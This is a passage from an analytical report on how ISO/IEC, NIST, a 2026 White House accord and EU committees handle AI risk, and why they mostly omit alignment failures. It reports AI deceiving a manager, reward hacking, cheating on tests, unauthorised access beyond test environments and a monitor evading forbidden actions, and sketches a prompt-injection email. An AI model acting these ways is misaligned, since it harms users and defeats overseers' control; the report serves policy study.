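Information security managers took the quality managers' method and added a list of specific precautions. John Backhouse, Carol Hsu and Leiser Silva trace the history in *Circuits of Power in Creating de jure Standards* (2006). In the early 1990s, Britain's Department of Trade and Industry brought together security managers from large companies, including Shell and BT, who pooled the contents of their firms' security manuals. BSI published the result in 1995 as BS 7799, a code of practice that set out what experienced people thought a sensible company should do.

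A second part, published in 1998, set requirements that an auditor could check. ISO and IEC adopted the code of practice in 2000 as ISO/IEC 17799 and turned the second part into ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005. Companies could now get a certificate for managing information security, as they already could for managing quality.

The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 has an annex of 93 controls, the standard's word for precautions such as backing up data or removing the accounts of people who have left. An organisation doesn't have to adopt them all. It assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them, and then compares its choices with the annex in case it has forgotten something. It then writes a statement of applicability, which gives a reason for including or excluding each control. A company that writes no software can leave out the control on secure coding if it explains why.

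This is more flexible than the Orange Book's fixed levels, but it makes the annex very influential, because a manager who leaves out a listed control must at least explain why in writing.

### The committee for AI

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, wrote ISO/IEC 42001. Its parent committee proposed the subcommittee at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017 and appointed an American, Wael William Diab, as chair. Diab's term now runs until the end of 2027, according to ISO, and the American standards body ANSI runs the secretariat. At the subcommittee's first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, members passed a resolution to include societal concerns in the programme of work.

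The committee has grown quickly. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) reports 32 published documents and more than 800 experts, about 250 of whom attend a typical full meeting. It gives the number of full member countries as 40 on one page and 45 on another. The committee's working groups cover foundations, data, trustworthiness, uses of AI and computing methods. Joint groups with other committees work on testing, health, functional safety and language.

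Much less is public about who these people are. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), a page by the parent committee, lists the officers and some editors with their national standards bodies, but not their employers or professions. Paul Cotton of Canada led the working group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001. Peter Deussen of Germany edited ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management. Adam Leon Smith of Britain, who later explained the EU's quality management standard, edited documents on bias and on the quality of AI systems. These few names, out of 800, don't show whether security specialists, quality managers or machine-learning researchers were in the majority, or which companies paid for people to attend.

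SC 42 exchanges documents with dozens of other committees, including those for information security, risk management, medical quality, lifts and cinematography. Outside organisations with liaison status include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the benchmark organisation MLCommons and the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies. None is mainly an alignment research group. Alignment researchers could still join through a national body, though they would need time and money. Gornet interviewed members of JTC 21, SC 42's European counterpart, and found that experts from large companies often worked in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to afford the work.

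### What ISO/IEC 42001 inherits

SC 42 chose a management-system standard early. It set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approved a study justifying it in April 2020 and approved the project in October 2020, about two years before ChatGPT came out. The drafters then worked within a form that others had designed, because ISO requires its management-system standards to share a structure and much of their wording. The main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 therefore have the same headings as those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001. They cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement.

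Under these clauses, senior managers have to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records, conduct internal audits and correct nonconformities. A quality manager would find almost all of this familiar.

The drafters took the annex of controls and the statement of applicability from ISO/IEC 27001. The annex in ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls, on subjects such as policies, data, the life cycle of an AI system, information for users and relations with suppliers. Some would help with an alignment failure, such as the controls on testing a system before release and monitoring it in operation, and the one that requires a way for staff to report concerns. But the organisation decides what to test for, so a company could meet the testing control by thoroughly testing a customer-service agent for accuracy and bias, and never check whether the agent lies about having finished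 a task.

The impact assessment draws less on ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, although it keeps their practice of written, repeatable assessments. Security managers normally consider how an incident would harm the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires the organisation to assess how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. This requirement broadens the subject and resembles the privacy assessments that data protection specialists already use. It helps organisations identify the people a system might harm, but is less useful for understanding how a system might come to act against its instructions.

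### Seven sources of risk

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives more detail about what could go wrong. It adapts ISO 31000, a general risk-management standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are the organisation's, such as fairness, security or safety. An annex to ISO/IEC 23894 lists seven sources of risk, and an annex to ISO/IEC 42001 repeats the list.

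| Risk source | What it covers | Nearest alignment concern |
|---|---|---|
| Complex environment | Situations too varied for designers to foresee them all | Unexpected behaviour in new situations |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | People can't get adequate information about the system | Deception is harder to notice |
| Level of automation | How much the system does without a person | Unauthorised action and loss of control |
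| Machine learning | Poor data, or data that an attacker has tampered with | Training that teaches the wrong thing |
| Hardware | Faulty components, or moving a model between machines | None |
| Life cycle | Mistakes in design, deployment, maintenance or retirement | Rewarding the wrong result, as a design mistake |
| Technology readiness | Unknown limits of new technology, complacency about old | Abilities or behaviour that nobody has discovered yet |

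The headings do not name reward hacking, deception, behaving differently under test, unauthorised action or loss of control. A reader who already worries about alignment can fit most of these problems under them, but a reader who hasn't heard of these problems probably wouldn't think of them from the list, which mostly describes unreliable software in difficult conditions. The entry on machine learning, for example, concentrates on bad data, although a model trained on excellent data can still learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward.

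The state of the science explains only part of this. Tests for deception and for whether models recognise an evaluation were immature when the drafters finished, but researchers had described reward hacking clearly by 2016. In April 2020, SC 42 approved the project that became TR 5469, the functional-safety report that names reward hacking. Deussen was editing the risk-management guidance that same year. Some committee members therefore knew about the problem, though they may not have been the ones who wrote the list.

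The mandate explains little, because SC 42 chose its own projects and no law told it what to include. The inherited form explains more, because a management-system standard has to suit a bank, a hospital and a software company, so its drafters tend to write broad headings and leave users to identify the hazards. Members of any profession would face the same pressure once they had agreed to write that kind of document. The drafters' training probably mattered most when people used to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 decided that AI needed a third standard of the same type. Without knowing who employed the drafters, nobody can rule out the simpler possibility that companies preferred a certificate that fit into audits they already paid for.

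### What an AI laboratory's certificate means

Several leading AI companies have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Amazon's cloud business announced one in November 2024 for services including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. Anthropic announced its own, issued by the certification firm Schellman, in January 2025. Google and Microsoft have certificates for some of their AI products.

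Each certificate has a scope, which states the activities or services the auditor examined. Within that scope, the certificate attests that the company's management system meets the standard, meaning that the company assesses risks, justifies its choice of controls, reviews its own work and corrects nonconformities. The certificate doesn't attest that a model is honest or will accept being switched off, and the auditor need not have tested the model. A buyer should therefore read the scope and, if the company will share it, the statement of applicability.

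The certificate has some value for alignment. If a company has chosen to test for deception, an auditor can check whether it runs the tests, who sees the results and whether anyone has ever delayed a release because of them. Outsiders would otherwise have to take the company's word for this. But the auditor would have less reason to object if the company had never listed deception as a risk.

PIP's staff hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming, much as a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. The auditors needed evidence from outside the company, such as the supplier's delivery figures. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a log kept by a separate system that the agent can't edit, which auditors could compare with the agent's own account of what it did.

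### SC 42's later work

SC 42 has published one document that deals directly with control, ISO/IEC TS 8200, in April 2024. It gives a framework for the controllability of automated AI systems, including how to observe a system's state and how the system moves from one state to another. Members agreed to ballot the proposal in spring 2021, so the committee was considering control well before it finished ISO/IEC 42001. But TS 8200 is a separate technical specification, and a company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without using it.

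The committee's plans for generative AI show how a group's speciality affects what it looks for. In the 2024 business plan, the data working group suggested standards on training data quality, bias, privacy, the origin of data sets and compatibility between systems, but none on models that deceive people or exceed their instructions. The joint group on testing was discussing a document on red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a language model misbehave. Red teaming would be more likely to find such behaviour, because testers could look for problems that nobody had listed.

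SC 42 agreed in April 2023 to ballot a proposal for guidance on human oversight, now numbered ISO/IEC 42105. It later began work on TS 25568, on addressing risks in generative AI systems. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, ILNAS, still listed both as under development in November 2025, along with a series on testing AI. Both titles use the word "guidance" rather than "requirements", so an auditor may have little to enforce even after they are published.

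## The United States: risk management, security and audit

The American government has also relied mostly on voluntary guidance for AI. Much of it comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published a general framework for managing AI risk in 2023 and has since focused on security. In September 2026 the heads of six companies signed an accord that relies instead on audits.

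### A framework from a measurement agency

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce. Its staff measure things, from the strength of concrete to the accuracy of face recognition, and don't regulate companies. In January 2021, Congress passed a law directing the agency to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST circulated two drafts, received about 400 sets of comments, and published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* in January 2023.

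Elham Tabassi, the engineer who led the framework's development, was known for a method of scoring the quality of fingerprint images. Reva Schwartz, who led NIST's research on bias in AI, had trained in phonetics and worked in forensic science. Both had spent years studying how reliably machines and people interpret evidence, a very different field from safety engineering or security. But the framework doesn't list its individual drafters, so we can infer little about the rest of the team from these two careers.

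The drafters took the structure from NIST's earlier frameworks for cybersecurity (2014) and privacy (2020). Each divides the work into a few functions, and then into dozens of outcomes that an organisation should achieve. The organisation picks the outcomes that matter to it, records them in a "profile" and compares the profile with what it does now. The cybersecurity framework's original functions were Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover, which suit a network under attack. For AI, the drafters chose Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which also apply when there is no attacker.

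A hospital might use the framework when it buys software that decides which X-rays a doctor should read first. Under Govern, the hospital makes someone responsible for the software. Under Map, it records what the software is for and whom a mistake could hurt. Under Measure, it tests how often the software misses a collapsed lung, and whether it misses them more often in some groups of patients. Under Manage, it decides whether that error rate is acceptable and who can switch the software off.

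The framework describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. Congress had already named most of these qualities in the 2021 law, so the list is better evidence of the drafters' mandate than of their training. The drafters took their definition of safety, which concerns danger to life, health, property or the environment, from an ISO/IEC document, and it is much like the definition of harm in functional safety.

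None of the seven qualities is about whether a system pursues the goal its makers gave it. "Valid and reliable" comes closest, but a model that has learned to cheat on its tests may look valid. Some of the outcomes would still help, such as having a way to deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and having evidence that the system can fail safely.

The drafters wrote that difficulty in measuring a risk does not make it high or low, and they included an outcome on tracking risks for which no metric exists yet. They therefore can't easily argue that they left alignment out because nobody could measure it.

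NIST argues that a general, voluntary framework can suit a hospital, a bank and a software company, and that companies share more of what they know with an agency that can't punish them. This is plausible, and the number of comments suggests that companies took the drafts seriously. But, as with ISO/IEC 42001, it is up to the organisation to consider deception, and under NIST's framework nobody checks whether it has.

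### What disappeared between April and July 2024

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told NIST to supplement the framework with a document on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. NIST released a draft of this *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* on 29 April 2024 and the final version on 26 July.

The draft listed "human-AI configuration" as a risk, covering ways that people and AI systems can work badly together. Its definition included over-reliance, emotional entanglement, the misalignment or mis-specification of goals, and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". The July definition kept only the human side, where people might treat the system as a person, distrust it without good reason, rely on it too much or become attached to it.

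NIST did not move misaligned goals or deceptive behaviour into any other risk definition in the profile. The closest is "confabulation", false content that a model states confidently and that may mislead or deceive users. Confabulation covers a model that is wrong, whereas the April wording could also cover a model that hides what it is doing.

The final version doesn't explain the deletion, but it says that the profile covers risks for which evidence already exists and leaves out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI [generative AI] systems". The drafters also cut the suggested actions from more than 400 to just over 200, so they may have deleted the words as part of a general effort to shorten the document.

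The appeal to evidence is reasonable for deception, because research on it was still new. In November 2023 Apollo Research had shown GPT-4, playing a stock trader in a simulation, making an illegal insider trade and then lying to its manager about it. A sceptic could fairly object that the researchers had built the scenario to pressure the model. The appeal to evidence is weaker for badly specified goals. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race but drove in circles, because hitting the same targets repeatedly earned more points than finishing. That program wasn't generative AI, but developers also train chatbots with rewards.

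The drafters' training doesn't explain the cut, because the same team had written the missing words three months earlier. The mandate doesn't explain it either, because Biden's order listed evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation" among the dangers of powerful models, which is very close to the April draft's wording. NIST sells no AI, so its own finances were not at stake, but AI companies were among the organisations that could comment. Finding out whether they pushed for the change would require comparing the comments with the edits. For now, lack of evidence is the most likely explanation, partly because it is the only one the drafters offered.

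### The safety institute becomes a security centre

The government announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. By the following autumn it had about a dozen staff, $10 million and no regulatory powers, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). Its definition of safety covered more than security. Araujo and colleagues trace that definition to a declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park in England, which mentions both deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

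The institute also hired people who knew about alignment, including Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had led alignment research at OpenAI and was appointed head of AI safety in April 2024. But its first draft guidelines, released on the same day as the final generative AI profile, dealt with people misusing powerful models to make weapons or attack computers. The emphasis on security therefore began before the change of government in 2025.

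In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre was to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI for backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour. These instructions clearly covered a model that a foreign adversary had made deceptive, but were much less clear about an American model that had accidentally learned to deceive.

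The administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre a role in assessing what foreign AI projects mean for national security, as Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains. The plan also called for research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which could eventually help people detect deception.

Supporters of the narrower mandate can point out that stolen data and disabled networks are real and often measurable harms, and that companies will cooperate with security testing. The accounting and consulting firm EY reports that in May 2026 several leading developers voluntarily agreed to give the centre access to their models before release. But Tech Policy Press's *Five questions the US government should answer* says the administration has reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. If so,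 outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the centre tests these models for anything besides security.

### Where a security control expects trouble to come from

NIST's computer security staff maintain SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls. In August 2025 they proposed a set of overlays for AI, which are selections from the catalogue adapted to particular situations. The proposed overlays cover five situations: using generative AI, using predictive AI, using a single AI agent, using several agents together, and developing AI.

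The catalogue of security controls is meant to help against human errors, natural disasters and equipment failures as well as attackers. But its users normally start by asking how much harm it would do to lose the confidentiality, integrity or availability of some information or system. The AI is usually one of the things they want to protect. A December 2025 draft that adapts NIST's cybersecurity framework to AI treats AI as a system to secure, a tool for defenders and a weapon for attackers.

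Suppose a company lets an AI agent read its email, open its files and pay its suppliers. An attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction to forward a confidential contract. A security specialist would limit which files the agent can open and which addresses it can write to, require a person to approve large payments, and keep a log on a separate machine. These controls limit the damage the agent can do if it is tricked.

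Now suppose there is no attacker, and the agent forwards the contract because it has worked out that this will get a supplier to answer faster. The same limits still work, just as a speed limiter on a robot arm works whatever the software has learned. The best argument for the security approach is probably that a company can restrict an agent's permissions today, before anyone knows how to read its intentions. The controls are also easier to enforce than most guidance on AI, because American federal agencies must already use the catalogue.

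The limits are less useful when the agent does harm with permissions it needs for its work. An agent allowed to pay suppliers can pay the wrong one. Security specialists know this problem from dishonest employees and have controls for it, but with employees they can also rely on the fear of dismissal or prison. Some harms also fall outside the three categories. Deleting its log would be a loss of integrity, but if the agent tells its user that it has checked figures when it hasn't, a security team might have nothing to report.

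The centre's newer work does treat the model itself as a possible source of harm. In January 2026 it asked the public for information about the security of AI agents and described three kinds of risk: an agent may read hostile data, such as the email with hidden text; someone may have tampered with the model; or the model may harm security without any hostile input, for example by gaming its specification or pursuing misaligned objectives. The last category brings back much of what NIST had deleted in July 2024, although a request for information imposes no requirements.

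Staff at the centre had already seen such behaviour. In late 2025 they described models cheating on the centre's tests, for instance by looking up the solutions online. They worried mainly that the cheating would make the results misleading.

Once agents were in use, the security specialists did consider alignment, but the request treats a misaligned objective as a concern because it might harm security. The centre's machine-learning researchers could have written a broader question, and Christiano's old institute might have asked one, but the centre's mandate was security. The following month, the centre announced an initiative on agent standards that similarly emphasises agents' security and identity and how they connect to other systems.

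### An accord written by company heads

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which the White House lists under SpaceX) and the president of OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that each company promises four layers of controls and audits. Each layer resembles something large companies already have for their accounts.

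| Layer in the accord | Nearest equivalent in a company's accounts |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use | Rules about who may approve a payment or record a sale |
| An internal team that checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed | The internal audit department |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | The outside accounting firm |
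| An independent committee of the board | The audit committee |

The accord names alignment, which the list of risk sources in ISO/IEC 42001 does not. But its examples are mostly about security: cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats (the areas Lutnick gave the centre in 2025), and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links this last phrase to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during testing, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed models that went beyond their test environments. The accord doesn't mention deception or models that behave differently when tested.

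The idea for Trump's AI accord came from Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, after a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Semafor's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026) first reported the story. According to The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the companies met Trump for lunch. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and administration officials helped shape it. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

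Zuckerberg started out as a programmer and Huang as an electrical engineer, so neither man's training explains why they chose audits, but Zuckerberg's experience running Facebook might. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, fined Facebook $5 billion over its handling of users' data. The FTC's order also required the company to set up an independent privacy committee of the board and submit to an outside assessor. Zuckerberg therefore certainly knew the method, though the similarity may be a coincidence, because boards have used audit committees for decades.

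Some of the officials who now follow up the accord know it too. In October, Trump set up a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises companies' financial reports and their auditors. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force soon told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models.

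### Standards that the companies will set for themselves

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the task force. They agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are supposed to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

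The wording suggests that the companies will write the standards. Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the signatories would have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", and the accord itself says the companies will meet regularly to update safety standards. Paktechstan's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026), a less established source, reports that the companies will deal with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor.

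The announcements don't name individual drafters. The companies employ many alignment researchers, who could write demanding standards about deception and tests. They also employ lawyers and compliance managers, who may prefer standards the company can be sure of meeting. Two months is a short time to write standards, and committees short of time tend to start from documents they already have.

Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The arrangement described so far is closer to each company policing itself, with an auditor it has chosen.

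### Internal control, from invoices to models

To accountants, "internal control" means the processes that give a company reasonable, but not absolute, assurance that it will meet its objectives, as Governance Authority's *Internal Control* explains. The best-known kind is internal control over financial reporting. After the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom published false accounts, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act requires managers of listed companies to assess these controls every year and, at larger companies, requires outside auditors to give an opinion on them.

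A simple control is a rule that nobody pays an invoice until it matches an order and a delivery note. The auditor first asks whether the rule would prevent false payments if everyone followed it, then samples payments to see whether people did follow it. If the auditor finds a gap that could let a large error into the accounts, the company has to disclose a "material weakness".

The same two questions make sense for an AI agent. Suppose a company uses a second model to read everything an agent does and block any action outside its instructions. An auditor could plant 100 forbidden actions among the ordinary ones and count how many the monitor stops. If it stops 96, the control looks good. But suppose the agent makes 50 forbidden attempts in a year, and the monitor has the same 96 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance that it stops them all is

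0.96⁵⁰ = 0.13

The chance that at least one attempt gets through is therefore 87 per cent. The real figure could be higher if the agent learns which attempts succeed and repeats them.

An auditor can tolerate a few missed errors because financial errors add up slowly. In a company that earns $2 billion a year, an auditor might treat errors below about $100 million as too small to change an investor's view. A thousand false invoices of $10,000 each add up to only $10 million. Nobody has an equivalent threshold for an AI agent, because it might do more harm with one action, such as deleting a hospital's records, than with a thousand small ones.

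Separation of duties also works differently for AI agents. In accounting, it works partly because an employee asked to join a colleague's fraud might refuse or confess. If the agent and its monitor are copies of the same model, they may share blind spots, or the monitor may approve whatever the agent does. An auditor who knew this would ask for a different model or a person to do the monitoring, while one who knew only accounting might accept the two copies as separate systems.

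The larger difference is the standard the auditor applies. For financial reporting, auditors commonly use a framework from COSO, a group of American accounting and finance associations, as Governance Authority's *Internal Control over Financial Reporting* notes. A company can't change that framework. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so deception could go unexamined here too. The company also has to hire the auditor a month before its minimum standards are due.

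Auditors have noticed some of these problems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001 and sells the kind of assessment the accord calls for. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules on auditors, arguing that a credible market would protect careful firms from cheaper, careless ones. Both auditors have a commercial interest in such rules, but the case of PIP's breast implants shows why a certifier that the manufacturer picks and pays may not inspect carefully. EY's *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) was advising company directors on the accord by early November.

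Auditors can make a good case for their own trade. They have rules on independence and on what counts as evidence, and much more practice than alignment researchers at checking whether a company acts on its own safety tests. Audit has also existed long enough for people to learn from its failures. When the German payments company Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist, EY had been approving its accounts for years. Other auditors could learn from this to confirm cash balances directly with the bank.

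But audit gets much of its force from the law. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report can go to prison. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no stated penalty for missing a deadline or ignoring an auditor. Its signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law. If Congress did that, it would have to decide whether the companies could keep choosing what their auditors look for.

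## The European Union's standards for high-risk AI

The European Union passed its law first and left much of the detail to standards committees. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for companies that provide "high-risk" AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or forms part of a medical device. Corporate Europe Observatory cites an estimate that such systems make up 10 to 15 per cent of all AI. Some of the duties are vague. Article 9, for example, requires providers to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level but gives no method for deciding what is acceptable.

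Since 2021, JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, has been working on standards to fill these gaps. Most providers of high-risk systems will check their own compliance, without an outside certifier like the one PIP deceived. If the standards omit a hazard, it may be no one else's job to look for it.

### Ten subjects

The Commission's request of May 2023 listed ten subjects, and JTC 21 grouped them into the documents below. The letters "prEN" mark a draft.

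| Subject | Standard | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | A documented system for how the provider runs its work |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Finding and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Data | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Relevant, representative data, checked for bias |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Automatic records, clear instructions, and people who can override or stop the system |
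| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Consistent performance despite errors and faults |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Protection against people who tamper with the data, the model or its inputs |
| Conformity assessment | A separate document | A way to check that a system meets the requirements |

The list closely follows existing professions. Quality management, security and data science each have their own row. The Act's article on human oversight draws on functional safety by requiring a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a "halt in a safe state", but it doesn't cover a system that interferes with the button. The cybersecurity article concerns unauthorised third parties, so it leaves out a system that misbehaves without an attacker.

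Of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, risk management could most easily cover alignment failures. Article 9 covers risks that arise when people use a system for its intended purpose, whether the cause is a bad sensor or a badly chosen reward. But the Act deals with loss of control under its separate rules for general-purpose models, so a drafter working on high-risk systems could reasonably think the subject was someone else's responsibility.

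The committee was late almost from the start. It first planned to put most of the requirements into a single document, the AI trustworthiness framework, which would refer readers to other standards for detail. One expert interviewed by Gornet said the group needed two years to write the proposal's two paragraphs. The European Commission's deadline for the whole set was 30 April 2025. About a dozen officials reviewed every draft that February, and the Commission says they found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the documents and how they fitted together. The Commission also replaced its original request in 2025 because it had written it before the Act was final.

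EN 18286 was the first of the standards to be completed, and Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect as a harmonised standard. When CEN-CENELEC announced that EN 18286 had been published, it still described the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as forthcoming.

The first duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, before companies had any cited standard to follow. In June the European Parliament and Council (2026) approved a law to postpone them, partly because the standards committee was late. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the unexpected difficulty of compliance to late standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the extension as up to two years. The Commission had proposed dates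 as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

### Who the members are

Three counts of JTC 21's members differ. Corporate Europe Observatory's list of 143 includes 78 people from companies and consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, 13 from civil society and 29 from elsewhere. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one person on the committee. Microsoft had four and IBM had four, along with six long-serving former employees.

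Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and added people whom other members had tagged or whose speaker profiles mentioned the committee. Several insiders thought the list looked accurate, but the Commission put the total at more than 200, so the search missed at least a quarter of the members. Gornet's interviews suggest a bias in who advertised their membership, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect one. Some of the experts Gornet interviewed complained that people promote their committee work on social media without ever taking part. Consultants have the most to gain from this because they sell their knowledge of standards, so LinkedIn may exaggerate their share.

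Gornet joined the committee through the French standards body and could see the membership list of Working Group 4, which deals with foundational and societal aspects of AI. She looked up the jobs of all 218 people on the list. Three quarters worked in the private sector, and almost a third of all members worked for large multinational companies. France had 49 members, Germany 25 and the United Kingdom 20.

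The Commission prefers a third figure, which comes from a questionnaire that a task group of the committee launched in March 2025. In it, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission doesn't say how many people answered. Some of the independents might also count as consultants in the other two figures. Gornet's figures are probably the most reliable of the three, although they cover only one working group.

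All three counts classify people by employer or interest, not profession, and include many who write nothing. One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that about fifteen people were active across all the European working groups. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that perhaps twenty people followed the work there and at most five wrote the text. The training of those few matters far more than the average background of 200 members, but nobody has published information about it.

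### Sixteen interviews

Gornet's interviews come closest to filling this gap. Between April and October 2024, she and a colleague interviewed sixteen members of JTC 21 for thirty minutes to three hours each. They chose people from different kinds of employers and recorded each person's background. Ten of the sixteen had joined through the French standards body, and three were women.

| Employer | Computer science | Governance and standards | Humanities, law or advocacy |
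|---|---|---|---|
| Largest technology companies | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Other large company | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Small companies | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Consultancies | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Private research institutes | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Universities | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Consumer organisation | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sample is too small, and too carefully balanced, to show what share of the committee each group makes up. But the middle column includes people whose profession is writing standards. Three of the four interviewees from large companies were specialists of this kind. One said, "I am technologically obsolete." Another explained that their company's standards staff worked only on standards, for cybersecurity as well as AI.

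These specialists know style rules and tactics that newcomers don't. ISO has a house style, and one interviewee received hundreds of comments on grammar and forbidden phrasing after submitting a first text. Another learned not to cite sources, because opponents would look them up and find something to attack. Computer scientists often felt out of place. One said that writing requirements was not their job, and another compared the first meetings to walking into a parliament. Some got bored with long arguments about wording and stopped coming.

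This affects which hazards the committee discusses. A standards specialist can organise a debate about cybersecurity or data quality because both have a vocabulary and earlier documents to copy from. Reward hacking has much less of either, so someone who has seen a model cheat on its tests would have to raise it. That person is more likely to be a machine-learning researcher, and these researchers find the meetings hardest to tolerate.

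### What divided the members

Gornet's interviewees disagreed about how much technical detail a standard should contain, and their positions only partly matched who employed them. Many people from industry wanted companies to set their own thresholds and document them. Some civil society experts took a similar position because they didn't think a technical committee should decide how much discrimination is acceptable. Computer scientists, mostly from universities, wanted as many technical requirements as possible so that companies could not exploit loopholes. Their training seems to have influenced this view, though most of them also had no product to protect.

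Gornet's study of published standards on AI fairness gives firmer evidence. She looked for coverage of bias, accessibility (whether everyone can use a system) and participation (whether the people affected have a say in it). The standards devoted to fairness were nearly all about bias, and the only one mainly about accessibility was a British document that was not limited to AI. Gornet thinks this is because machine-learning specialists have studied bias for years but are unfamiliar with accessibility and participation.

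The mandate also favored bias over accessibility, because the AI Act requires checks for bias and the Commission requested no standard on accessibility. But ISO and IEC had published their report on bias in 2021, three years before the Act became law. Drafters from one field left out a hazard that a document from outside that field covered, which is close to what the training explanation predicts.

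Employers can influence standards more directly. National delegations cast the votes, and a multinational company can join the standards body of every country where it has an office. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations. One of Gornet's interviewees presented a proposal, and within ten seconds seven people from seven countries raised their hands against it. All seven worked for the same team leader at one company. An unnamed expert told Corporate Europe Observatory a very similar story, though this may be the same person describing the same incident. Other interviewees told Gornet that they had seen companies do the same thing.

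The charge that companies deliberately empty standards of content is harder to judge. An academic complained to Gornet that an international AI standard defines "performance" only as a "measurable result", which is unhelpful to someone testing a model. But ISO uses the same definition throughout its management-system standards, including those for quality, so the drafters may simply have copied it. A quality manager could have accepted the phrase because it was familiar, even if a lobbyist liked it because it was vague.

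### EN 18286

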